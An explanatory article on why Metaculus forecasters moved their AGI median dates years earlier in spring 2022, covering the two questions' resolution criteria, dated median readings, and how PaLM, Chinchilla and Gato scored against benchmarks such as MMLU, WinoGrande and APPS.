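# Why Metaculus forecasts for artificial general intelligence moved years earlier in spring 2022

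## The two Metaculus questions and what would settle them

Between April and June 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for the first "weakly general" artificial intelligence from the early 2040s to about 2028. The date moved earlier in steps, after the announcements of two language models, Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla, and of DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could chat, caption pictures, play Atari games and move a robot arm.

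Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly a machine with the breadth of human intellectual ability, but researchers have never agreed on a test for it. *Barnettian AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), describes how one person can hold that Gato already qualifies and another that no machine ever will, even though the two may expect exactly the same things of the next few years. A date for AGI therefore means little without specific criteria. The Metaculus question writers set out their criteria in some detail, and the 2022 medians are forecasts of when those criteria would be met.

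### From many forecasts to one date

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus, which opened to the public in 2015. Its users give probabilities for future events, and the site scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that anyone can sign up. Users do not buy or sell anything, unlike traders in a prediction market.

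When a question asks for a date, a user draws a probability distribution over possible dates. Metaculus's recent help pages describe an interface in which the user shapes a bell-like curve with sliders and can combine up to five such curves with different weights. Someone who expects a system either within five years or not before 2060 can therefore draw two humps. If the question has an open upper bound, the user can also assign some probability to dates beyond the end of the axis.

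The area under the curve up to date t is F(t), the probability that the event has happened by then. The median is the date at which F(t) reaches 0.5, and the middle 50% range runs from the date at which it reaches 0.25 to the date at which it reaches 0.75. In early 2025, for example, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), the stricter of the two questions, had a median of April 2030 and a middle range from October 2026 to April 2038. The forecasters together put a quarter of the probability before that range and a quarter after it, including 1.7% after 2199. The median therefore means that they gave even odds of the event happening by April 2030, not that they predicted it would happen that year.

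Metaculus calculates the community median from individual forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones. The median can move even when no forecaster changes their mind, as an example from the help pages shows for a yes-or-no question. Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the median is 70%. Cedar then forecasts 20%, and the median drops to 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it drops to 50%.

The futurist David Wood wrote in Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI* (June 2022) that sites like Metaculus also give more weight to contributors with good reputations. Metaculus did publish a figure weighted this way, called the Metaculus Prediction. The community median is a separate figure that gives a novice's forecast the same weight as a veteran's from the same date.

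Only the site's administrators can resolve a question, meaning declare it settled. They follow its resolution criteria, the written conditions for counting the event as having happened, which Metaculus compares to a legal contract. Background notes on the question page do not count. If events don't fit the criteria, the administrators can resolve the question as "Ambiguous", and nobody gets a score. Forecasters therefore have to predict when a machine will pass the named tests, even if they expect one to be obviously intelligent and still fail them.

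### The weak question

The weak question opened in January 2020. Wood copied out its four criteria in June 2022. A single system has to meet all of them.

The first is a Turing test, which the system must pass "reliably" and which must be "of the type" used to award the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Hugh Loebner, an American inventor, sponsored a yearly contest of this kind from 1991. Stuart Shieber's *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* describes the first contest. The organisers eased the rules because they saw no chance that any program would pass the test as Turing had defined it. They found ten judges through a newspaper advertisement, chose them for having no special expertise in computer science, and had them talk to six programs and four people.

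Later finals were harder. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a May 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the 2018 format from archived pages. There were four judges, four programs, four people and four rounds, and in each round a judge questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes by instant message. A program that fooled half the judges would win the silver medal, but none ever did. The same post points out that even a perfect imitator would sometimes lose by bad luck. If the judges can only guess, the chance that at least two of the four choose wrongly is 11/16, or about 69%. A flawless machine would therefore miss the medal in nearly one contest out of three, which is hard to reconcile with the word "reliably".

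A selection round of twenty fixed questions, with no follow-up, preceded the 2018 finals. In *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018), one program was asked whether it consented to a recording of the conversation, replied "really, tell me more" and scored zero. In the finals, the judges could find a program's weak point and keep pressing on it. The LessWrong post called the Turing test the hardest of the four criteria for this reason, since it is the only one with an opponent. A contestant also has to hide its strengths. Steve Worswick, whose program Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018, observed that a machine does not sound very human if it knows the exact population of Norway.

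The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, in a format without judges, so by the time the weak question opened, nobody was holding the test that this criterion refers to. The phrase "of the type" leaves room for a substitute, and Metaculus has a general policy of replacing a defunct source with a functional equivalent. Still, the lack of a contest meant that the question might not resolve clearly. A separate question about the first silver medal, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), drew five forecasters, and Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous about a month after it opened.

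The second criterion is a score of at least 90% on a "robust version" of the Winograd Schema Challenge. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous reference that common sense can resolve but grammar can't. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" means the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. The original challenge had fewer than 300 items, and language models could answer many of them from word associations alone. WinoGrande, the data set that the criterion gives as an example, was built to fix this. In 2019, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI collected about 44,000 items from crowd workers, each a sentence with a blank and two candidates to fill it, and then used an algorithm to remove those with word associations that gave away the answer. Guessing scores 50%, and people score about 94%. The criterion also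 accepts a comparable data set if people score at least 90% on it.

Third, the system must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American university admissions exam, from about 2015 to 2020. In 2016 that meant 600 points out of 800. The system gets only images of the exam pages, so it has to read the diagrams as well as the words. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams, along with any other mathematics that is arguably distinct from the SAT. This limit is meant to stop the system from memorizing the exam, but it is difficult to verify for a model trained on a large part of the internet, where past papers and practice tests are common.

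The last criterion involves the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player steers an explorer through an underground pyramid, collecting keys and avoiding skulls. Most learning programs improve by tracking which actions earn points, but in this game a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any. One learning method that DeepMind trained on dozens of Atari games in 2015 scored zero on this one. The weak question requires a system that learns the game from the screen and the standard controls and explores all 24 rooms using less than 100 hours of real-time play. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames, whereas researchers at the time commonly allowed their programs 200 million.

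### The strong question

The strong question has four criteria as well, and each is a harder relative of something in the weak one, apart from the robot.

Its Turing test lasts two hours, and the participants can send each other images and audio files as well as text. The test must be adversarial, meaning that the judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants, and to unmask the machine. A single success is enough if Metaculus's administrators think the test was well designed. The question doesn't specify a pass mark. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on AI forecasting, set one in a separate question, Metaculus's *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which opened that July. In that version, the judges and the human participants must all be experts in how AI systems fail, and the machine passes if at least half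 the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants.

The second criterion requires the system to assemble a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, a 1979 Formula One car, or something equivalent. The system receives human-readable instructions and "appropriate actuators", meaning suitable robot arms and hands, and must do the rest on its own. Again, one demonstration is enough. The weak question requires no physical manipulation, so a forecaster could expect rapid progress with text and images but still predict a late date for the strong question because of the assembly task.

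The third criterion concerns MMLU, a multiple-choice test that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in September 2020. It has nearly 16,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues found that crowd workers scored about 35%, and estimated that specialists, each answering in their own field, would average about 90%. The strong question requires that 90% average and at least 75% in every subject, so a model that averages 92% but scores 74% in abstract algebra fails.

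The fourth task is writing programs. APPS, which Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues published in May 2021, contains 10,000 problems from coding-practice and contest websites at introductory, interview and competition levels. A model reads each problem in English and writes a complete program, which the examiners run on a set of test cases. Under "strict" accuracy, a program earns credit only if it passes every test case. The strong question requires 90% strict accuracy at the interview level on the first attempt ("top-1"). Top-k accuracy instead counts the best of k programs, which can produce a much higher score. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would have about an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

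The weak question's text described its four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person, although a typical graduate may lack the patience for *Montezuma's Revenge*. The strong question's text gives only the much weaker assurance that at least some humans can complete each task. Probably no one could score 75% in all 57 subjects of MMLU and also solve 90% of the APPS problems on the first attempt, so these two criteria together require more breadth than any human has.

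### One system for everything

Both questions rule out bundling specialised programs that might each pass some of these tests separately. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a copy of the strong question on a betting site, reproduces the rule in full. The system must be unified in the sense that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on a question-and-answer task, or report its progress and identify objects while it assembles the model car. The weak question's examples are explaining an answer to an SAT problem and talking about a video game while playing it. The rule is meant to exclude a set of sub-systems "cobbled together", each good for one test, and does not require any special power of introspection. How much integration is enough remains a matter of judgement. People could disagree, for example, about whether a language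 model qualifies if it passes control of the video game to a separate game-playing program.

Because of the clause, the forecast date also depends on whether researchers want to build such a system. A single system cannot meet all four criteria until the hardest one can be met, and it may come much later if nobody cares to build it. David Johnston, who had a forecast on the weak question, made this point in the discussion under Jotto999 (2022), *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. Johnston's main doubt had been whether anyone would try to do "wordy things" and game playing in one system. If that combination never became an exciting area of research, the question might resolve long after a determined team could have settled it. The 2042 forecast therefore partly reflected expectations about what researchers would find interesting.

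The strong question, at least, can resolve without anyone running the tests. It can resolve on a direct demonstration, on a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system could meet the criteria, or on a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author, whichever comes first. The date that counts is the day the system and its abilities first became public.

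### Where the wording came from

*Barnettian AGI* credits the weaker definition to a Metaculus user called Anthony, presumably Aguirre, and the stricter one to Barnett. The second question grew out of complaints about the first, which originally used its four tests to define "an artificial general intelligence", without the word "weakly". People quoted its median as a date for AGI, or even for AI that transforms the world economy, and other forecasters repeatedly had to point them to the criteria. Some of these forecasters partly blamed the platform, because the headline implied more than the criteria required. Barnett drafted a more demanding question and invited comments on it, and it opened on 23 August 2020.

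The questions use exam scores and a toy car largely because Metaculus's rules call for questions that any reader could settle in the same way before and after the event. The site gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question. Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, conceded that the criteria were not quite what people usually mean by AGI, but supposed that a forecasting contest needs something objective. This seems right, since the site exists to score forecasts, and users will not accept a score that depends on somebody's feeling about whether a machine is really intelligent. In the discussion under Jotto999's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought that many forecasts of "AGI" would be very hard to judge, with at least a few years of ambiguity either way, and could easily imagine someone arguing that AGI had already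 arrived.

Wording that is specific enough to check can also make a question impossible to settle. Barnett proposed clarifications to deal with this. Under his replacement text, a single demonstration, or one that is "sufficiently similar", would be enough for both the Turing test and the Ferrari task, so the question could be settled without repeated trials of exactly the right kind.

Donald Hobson, another participant in that discussion, listed ways the new text could still fail to capture what was intended. The Turing test might last an hour and fifty minutes, or run without audio because someone had spilled coffee in the speakers. A robot with excellent hardware and many hand-written rules might build the Ferrari without having any general ability, or a very capable system might fail because its hand was too crude. Hobson thought the most likely problem was that whoever had such a machine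 would not be interested in running the test. The developers' statement and the committee vote partly address this last problem. Jotto999 agreed that narrow questions can miss what they are meant to measure, and recommended asking several of them from different angles.

The strong question's text has changed more than once. The question opened in August 2020, before MMLU or APPS had appeared, so the two criteria that name them must have been added later. Barnett's clarifications were still a proposal under discussion beneath a post of 20 May 2022, and Wood's copy from June contains them almost word for word. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, by February 2026 the MMLU criterion had lost its 75% minimum for each subject and kept only the 90% average. The question remains open, and Metaculus gives a current estimate of April 2030. Medians from autumn 2020 and June 2022 are therefore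 dates for somewhat different events, and an earlier date in June 2022 need not mean that anybody had come to expect faster progress.

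## How the median dates moved from 2020 to autumn 2022

Metaculus charts each question's history, but most accounts of spring 2022 rely on figures copied from the site on particular days. Leong did this on 12 April 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, gave a lower figure six days later. That prompted New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), a blog post updated with new readings of the weak question until December. A reader answering Gaensbauer's *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022) posted both medians on 20 April. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023) gave both for 31 October 2022.

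The only figures for the first days of April come from a comment on *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), a LessWrong post whose author was alarmed by that week's papers. (EA is effective altruism, a movement with many members who worry about AI.)

Figures from before April 2022 are rougher because people reported them later. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a news article from after GPT-4's release in March 2023, dates some of its earlier values only as "a year ago". Leong (2023) gave both medians in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* the same month.

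| Date of reading | Question | Median | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Weak | 2050 | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | Weak | 2032 | Comment under Leong |
| November 2020 | Weak | 2032 | Comment under Leong |
| October 2021 | Weak | 2047 | Comment under Leong |
| Probably December 2021 | Strong (inferred) | 2052 | Rob Bensinger, under Jotto999 |
| "About a year" before spring 2023 | Weak | October 2042 | The Decoder |
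| "A year" before spring 2023 | Strong | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| *29 March 2022* | | *DeepMind publishes Chinchilla* | |
| First days of April 2022 | Weak (inferred) | 2043 | Comment on the retracted post |
| *4 April 2022* | | *Google announces PaLM* | |
| *6 April 2022* | | *OpenAI announces DALL-E 2* | |
| About 8–10 April 2022 | Weak (inferred) | 2039 | Comment on the retracted post |
| 12 April 2022 | Weak | 2036 | Leong |
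| 18 April 2022 | Weak | 2033 | Astral Codex Ten |
| 19 April 2022 | Weak | November 2032 | New Savanna |
| 20 April 2022 | Weak | 2032 | Answer to Gaensbauer |
| 20 April 2022 | Strong | 2045 | Answer to Gaensbauer |
| 21 April 2022 | Weak | January 2032 | New Savanna |
| *12 May 2022* | | *DeepMind announces Gato* | |
| Mid- to late May 2022 | Strong | 2040 | Bensinger, same discussion |
| Late May 2022 | Strong (inferred) | 2035 | Bensinger, under Jotto999 |
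| June 2022 | Weak | October 2028 | Transpolitica |
| June 2022 | Strong | April 2038 | Transpolitica |
| 19 June 2022 | Weak | January 2029 | New Savanna |
| 3 July 2022 | Weak | March 2029 | New Savanna |
| July 2022 | Strong (inferred) | June 2036 | Later comment, same discussion |
| September 2022 | Strong (inferred) | July 2043 | Later comment, same discussion |
| 31 October 2022 | Weak | 2028 | Hadshar |
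| 31 October 2022 | Strong | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | Weak | October 2027 | New Savanna |
| 24 March 2023 | Weak | A little over two years away | Leong |
| 24 March 2023 | Strong | About ten years away | Leong |
| Spring 2023 | Weak | January 2026 | The Decoder |
| Spring 2023 | Strong | October 2031 | The Decoder |

### The weak question

The weak question's median had fallen sharply once before. It started at about 2050, when only some 20 people had made a forecast, and dropped to 2032 by August 2020. OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 during that period. Over the next 14 months, the median climbed back to 2047. One commenter under Leong's post wondered whether it rose because OpenAI had not announced a GPT-4, and then fell because people saw PaLM as the equivalent. The fall in April 2022 returned the median to a date it had reached less than two years earlier.

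Alexander still called the April move the sharpest correction in the question's history, and he seems right about its speed. According to the comment on the retracted post, the median went from 2043 to 2039 in a week. The comment doesn't name the question, but it gives a count of 298 forecasters. That fits the weak question, which grew from 284 forecasters to 354 in the month before 12 April. The median was 2036 by 12 April and 30 January 2032 by 21 April, so it had fallen about eleven years in under three weeks. On 19 April, New Savanna's author saw it at November 2032 at two in the afternoon, June 2032 less than three hours later, and February 2032 early the next morning.

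The forecasts were still very spread out. According to the answer to Gaensbauer, the middle 50% of the distribution on 20 April ran from 2026 to 2044, and its upper end was later than the median had been at the start of the month.

The effect of Gato is harder to date, because New Savanna's log has no entries between 21 April and 19 June. The median fell by another three years in those two months. At least some of this happened soon after Gato, since commenters on Jotto999's post of 20 May were already discussing how much Metaculus had updated on it. In June, Transpolitica reported a median of October 2028, from 497 forecasters who had made 1,540 predictions. The median then hardly moved for the rest of the year.

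Metaculus also had a question about when its top forecasters would expect AGI as of that summer, *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020). The answer was June 2030. The question page doesn't specify which AGI question it means, but it opened on 15 July 2020, before the strong question existed, so it probably refers to the weak one. If so, the top forecasters' date was about a year later than the whole community's, which was March 2029 on 3 July. The 81 people who forecast this answer had a median of May 2035 when the question closed on 26 April, with a middle range from May 2031 to October 2040.

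### The strong question

The earliest reading found of the strong median that was recorded at the time is from 20 April 2022, when the median was 2045, with a middle range from 2032 to 2067. Three later accounts give some idea of where it had been before then, but they do not agree very well.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the 2020 median at "50 years away", which would be about 2070, though its chart caption gives the same figure as a mean. The Decoder gives a date of mid-2057 for "a year" before spring 2023. That cannot be exactly right if the year ended after 20 April 2023, but it could describe the forecast in the last weeks before the models came out.

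The third account is Rob Bensinger's comment under Jotto999's post that Metaculus had "updated from 2052 to 2035", which did not name the question. It can hardly be the weak question, whose median had already reached 2032 a month earlier and had not been as late as 2052 in any reading since the question opened. In another comment, Bensinger compared a December 2021 prediction by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with question 5121, the strong question, and gave that question's median at the time as 2040. So 2052 is probably the strong median from around December 2021. The 2035 figure is less certain, because Bensinger gave 2040 at about the same time and Transpolitica found a median of April 2038 in June, from 239 forecasters and 581 predictions.

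A later commenter in that discussion reported that the median for "the general AI question" had moved from 28 June 2036 in July to 30 July 2043 in September, and then back to 13 March 2038 at some later date. The commenter was checking two predictions by an experienced forecaster, who had given an 80% chance that the median would shorten by five years at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would lengthen by five. Both had now happened. The wording suggests that these dates are for the strong question. They can't be for the weak question, whose median was March 2029 in early July and still 2028 at the end of October. Hadshar's strong median of 2040 on 31 October is also consistent with this reading, since it falls between the September and later figures.

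The strong question's median fell nine years, from 2045 on 20 April to 2036 in July, then regained seven by September, which left it only about two years earlier than in April. Measured from 2052, it fell sixteen years and regained less than half of that. The weak question had no such rebound. It also had about twice as many forecasters in June, so a handful of new predictions would have moved its median less.

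### A straight line through a bent history

In March 2023, a commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* used code by Rylan Schaeffer to plot the whole history of the strong question and fit a straight line to it. On that line, the predicted date of AGI moved 5.5 years earlier per calendar year, and would meet the present on 9 October 2025. A first version, made before the commenter downloaded the data again, gave 6.5 years per year and a meeting date about four months sooner. Fitting only the forecasts from 2022 onwards gave 16 years per year and a meeting date of 31 October 2023. The question is still open, so these extrapolations were wrong.

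The slope and the end point are enough to reconstruct the first line:

y = 2025.77 − 5.5 (x − 2025.77)

This gives a median of about 2040 for late March 2023, but the actual median was about ten years away, or 2033. The steeper line gives 2033 for that month. It also gives about 2053 for the start of 2022, close to Bensinger's 2052. This somewhat supports a starting point in the early 2050s, although an estimate from a fitted line is weaker evidence than a recorded median.

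The first line fits badly because the history looks like an upside-down V. As another participant pointed out, the median drifted later throughout 2021 and then dropped. This person put the turn in December 2021 and found it puzzling. Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2, Gato and Flamingo (a DeepMind model for images and text) would have been an obvious explanation for a turn in or after February 2022. But 2021 had also been full of research showing that larger models worked better, and the participant could not remember anything pivotal that December.

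Someone else replied that the data were too noisy to place the turn in a particular month, since some forecasts from early 2022 had later dates than those from late 2021. They did suggest one possible cause, chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering. This technique had begun to attract attention around then. Another suggestion was that the dates had dropped steeply once, in early 2022, with slow, noisy movement before and after, rather than declining steadily.

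The surviving figures do not settle this. If The Decoder's figure of mid-2057 is from March or early April 2022, the strong question's median was still rising after December. Its readings in the second half of 2022 ranged from 2036 to 2043, which looks more like noise around a new level than a steady fall, but the median dropped again to about 2033 by March 2023. The weak question gives some support to the earlier turn, because its median fell from 2047 in October 2021 to 2043 in the first days of April 2022.

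### What the timing can settle

PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato cannot have caused the first four years of the weak question's fall, because they were not yet public. Chinchilla had been out for only a few days. The median fell the other fifteen years, from 2043 to October 2028, after the releases began.

The release dates don't show how much of that fifteen-year shift was due to each model, because Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2 all appeared within nine days and people were discussing them together. Alexander also mentioned a paper on "Socratic Models" and a very pessimistic essay by Yudkowsky from the start of the month, though he was unsure whether something like the essay could move a forecast. The later drop is also hard to attribute to one model, because Flamingo came out at the end of April, between the same two readings as Gato.

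The weak median fell by about four years between 12 and 21 April, although none of the models in the table came out in those days. People may have needed a week or two to read the papers, or they may have been reacting to the news that the median had moved. Either is possible because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so a few new predictions can move the median. By a rule of thumb quoted in the comment on the retracted post, a substantial change takes roughly √n new predictions on a question with n forecasters, or about 17 for 298 forecasters.

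Forecasters' own explanations are better evidence of cause than the dates are. David Johnston had doubted that anyone would combine language and game playing in one system. His forecast was 2034 when the community's was 2042, and he moved it to 2026 on the news of Gato, which combined the two. But in the same comment he said, "I also tend to defer somewhat to the community."

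## How close PaLM, Chinchilla and Gato came to each criterion

The PaLM, Chinchilla and Gato papers give direct scores for only two of the eight Metaculus criteria, WinoGrande in the weak question and MMLU in the strong one. For the other six, they report at best a result on a related task, such as stacking blocks instead of assembling a model car.

### The three models

PaLM was by far the largest of the three. It is a language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues at Google gave it 540 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3. They trained it on 780 billion tokens, about half of them from social media conversations and most of the rest from web pages and books. The design was mostly conventional, but the model's abilities at that size, after seeing only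 a few examples, were new. It explained jokes that the researchers had written for the purpose, and solved 58% of a set of school math word problems when it wrote out its steps and used a calculator. On some tasks, the 540-billion-parameter version improved on the 62-billion one by far more than the researchers had expected from the results of smaller versions.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla as a test of a prediction about how to divide a computing budget between model size and training data. DeepMind's previous large model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters, 70 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same amount of computation. It had nearly the same design as Gopher and used the same collection of text,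 with small changes to the training method, and it outperformed Gopher on almost every task tested.

Gato was far smaller, at about 1.2 billion parameters, but it could do more than write. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) converted text, image patches, button presses and robot joint movements into sequences of tokens, and trained one network to continue any of them. The network continued a video game sequence with a button press and a chat with words. Earlier researchers had often trained a separate copy of one design for each task, whereas Gato used the same parameters for all of them. Only about 15% of its training sample came from text and image collections, and the rest came from records of programs playing games and controlling real or simulated robots.

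Reed and colleagues count 604 tasks in Gato's training. They ran Gato 50 times on each simulated control task and placed its average score on a scale from 0% (random actions) to 100% (the specialist program whose behaviour it had copied). Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks, about three quarters of the total. The total appears to include eight text and image collections that have no such expert score, but excluding them hardly changes the share. Gato was less versatile than the number of tasks suggests, since 254 of them were levels of a single 3D environment, DeepMind Lab.

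### Too little text for their size

Of the three papers, Chinchilla's had the most to do with future models. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With a fixed budget, a developer who doubles the size of the model has to halve the text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had advised spending most of any increase on size. Given ten times the computation, a developer was to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Other developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3, Gopher and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia all trained on about 300 billion tokens.

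Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate the best way to divide computation between model size and training text. First, they trained models of each size for several lengths of time and picked the best result at each level of computation. Second, they fixed nine amounts of computation and varied the model size within each, which produced valley-shaped curves with the best size at the bottom. Third, they fitted a formula to all the results. The three methods estimated that the best model size grows in proportion to Cᵃ, where C is the amount of computation and a is 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, depending on the method. Earlier work had put a at 0.73. The new estimates imply that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate, each slightly more than tripling when computation increases tenfold.

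The older estimate was wrong partly because of how the OpenAI researchers handled the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually over a run, and the final reduction improves the model a good deal. The researchers used the same schedule for all their models and estimated the results of shorter runs from readings taken in the middle of long ones, before this final reduction. This made training on less data look worse than it was and distorted the estimate of how much text to add as budgets grew. Most of their models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

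The fitted formula shows what Gopher was missing:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on too little text. With Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted values (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), Gopher's penalties are about 0.05 for size and 0.25 for text. Chinchilla, the smaller model, has penalties of about 0.08 and 0.16. Its lower text penalty more than offsets its higher size penalty, so its total loss is 1.94, compared with 1.99 for Gopher.

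This result matters for future scores because it showed that models could improve without extra computing power. The usual rule of thumb drawn from the paper is about 20 training tokens per parameter. Chinchilla used 20, while PaLM used only 1.4. If a model with N parameters is trained on D = 20N tokens, training takes C = 120N² operations, so the best size for a given budget is √(C/120). PaLM's budget of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations would have been enough to train a model of about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens. By the Chinchilla formula, such a model would have predicted text better than PaLM did, and it would have needed much less computing power to run. Anyone who read the two papers, a week apart, could see that the new record-holder had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on.

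Chinchilla and Gopher were the only two large models that Hoffmann and colleagues could compare directly, and their rule for anything bigger was an extrapolation. The rule also made text the scarce resource, since by their estimate a model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens, far more than anyone was using. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule, about 20 training tokens per parameter, gives only the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Developers have since used far more tokens per parameter because a smaller model with more training costs less to use.

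### MMLU: closer on average than in mathematics

The strong question requires an average of 90% on MMLU and, as worded in 2022, at least 75% in each of the 57 subjects. GPT-3 had averaged 43.9%. Gopher reached 60.0% in December 2021 and Chinchilla reached 67.6% in March 2022, each given five worked examples per subject. Chowdhery and colleagues report 69.3% for PaLM. Forecasters may not have known PaLM's score that spring, because a comparison published in July still listed Chinchilla's as the record.

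*Scaling Language Models* (2021), the Gopher paper, says Gopher almost halved the gap between GPT-3 and human experts. This is generous, since Gopher closed 16 of 46 points, or about a third. Chinchilla closed about half the gap. A model would still have had to eliminate two thirds of PaLM's errors to reach the threshold.

The floor was further away. In the scores that Hoffmann and colleagues list for each subject, Gopher reached 75% in 12 subjects and Chinchilla in 29. Chinchilla scored above 90% in four, all of them to do with politics, law or society: US foreign policy, high school government and politics, sociology and international law. Its weakest subjects were mostly mathematical:

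| Subject | Gopher | Chinchilla | Chinchilla's distance from 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract algebra | 25.0% | 31.0% | 44.0 points |
| High school mathematics | 23.7% | 31.9% | 43.1 points |
| College mathematics | 37.0% | 32.0% | 43.0 points |
| Formal logic | 35.7% | 33.3% | 41.7 points |
| High school physics | 33.8% | 36.4% | 38.6 points |
| Moral scenarios | 40.2% | 36.5% | 38.5 points |
| Econometrics | 43.0% | 38.6% | 36.4 points |
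| Global facts | 38.0% | 39.0% | 36.0 points |

Chinchilla did little better than guessing in abstract algebra. The table includes all four subjects in which it did worse than Gopher. These declines may mean little, because some subjects have only about 100 questions and a model can gain or lose five of those by luck. But Chinchilla made none of the large gains in these subjects that it made elsewhere, and better text prediction evidently did not always improve performance in mathematics.

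PaLM averaged 81% in the social sciences but only about 56% in science, technology and mathematics, so it was still below the floor in at least some of those subjects. Language models generally shared this weakness. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), which analyses the answers of 4,272 models, found average accuracy below 50% on most questions in subjects such as abstract algebra and high school mathematics.

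The models may have memorized some of the correct answers. According to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the test, students collected the questions from free online sources, and the models had trained on a great deal of web text. Hoffmann and colleagues worried about such leakage for some of their other tests, because Chinchilla had trained on four times as much text as Gopher, but they were less concerned about MMLU.

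### WinoGrande: nearly there, or already there

A model's score on WinoGrande, the common-sense test in the weak question, depends heavily on how researchers give the test. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains only the sentence to be solved. In a one-shot or few-shot test, it also contains one or several solved examples. Researchers can also fine-tune the model, which adjusts its parameters using thousands of training sentences.

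| Condition | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla | PaLM | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 70.2% | 70.1% | 74.9% | 81.1% | |
| One-shot | 73.2% | | | 83.7% | |
| Few-shot | 77.7% | | | 85.1% | |
| Fine-tuned | | | | | 91.3% |

PaLM was about five points short of the required 90%, and Chinchilla about fifteen. The best fine-tuned model in 2019 scored 79.1%, according to *WinoWhat* (2025). In 2022 PaLM, a general model, beat that score with a few examples and no special training.

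A specialised system had already passed 90%, however. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, published in January 2022, reports 91.2% for a program called UNICORN and attributes little of this to progress in common-sense reasoning. The question's wording does not exclude fine-tuning, so the test was within reach before PaLM appeared. But the question required a unified system, so nobody could use UNICORN for this criterion and other programs for the remaining three. PaLM was new in scoring near the threshold while also being able to do hundreds of other things with text.

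The scores are not perfectly comparable because WinoGrande's test answers are private, and researchers often report results on a separate validation set of 1,267 sentences instead. General models were slow to gain the last few points. A year later, GPT-4 scored 87.5% with a few examples in its prompt.

### Programming: almost nothing on the first attempt

The strong question's programming criterion was much further from being met. It requires a system to solve 90% of the 3,000 interview-level test problems in the APPS benchmark on the first attempt. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) describes this level as comparable to the questions that companies ask programmers in technical interviews.

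*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that OpenAI's Codex, a version of GPT-3 further trained on code, solved 0.14% of the interview-level problems in APPS. GPT-Neo, a smaller public model fine-tuned on APPS, had solved 0.57%. Codex was at some disadvantage because it had learned mostly to write single functions, whereas APPS problems require whole programs. It also often found a correct method that ran too slowly to pass.

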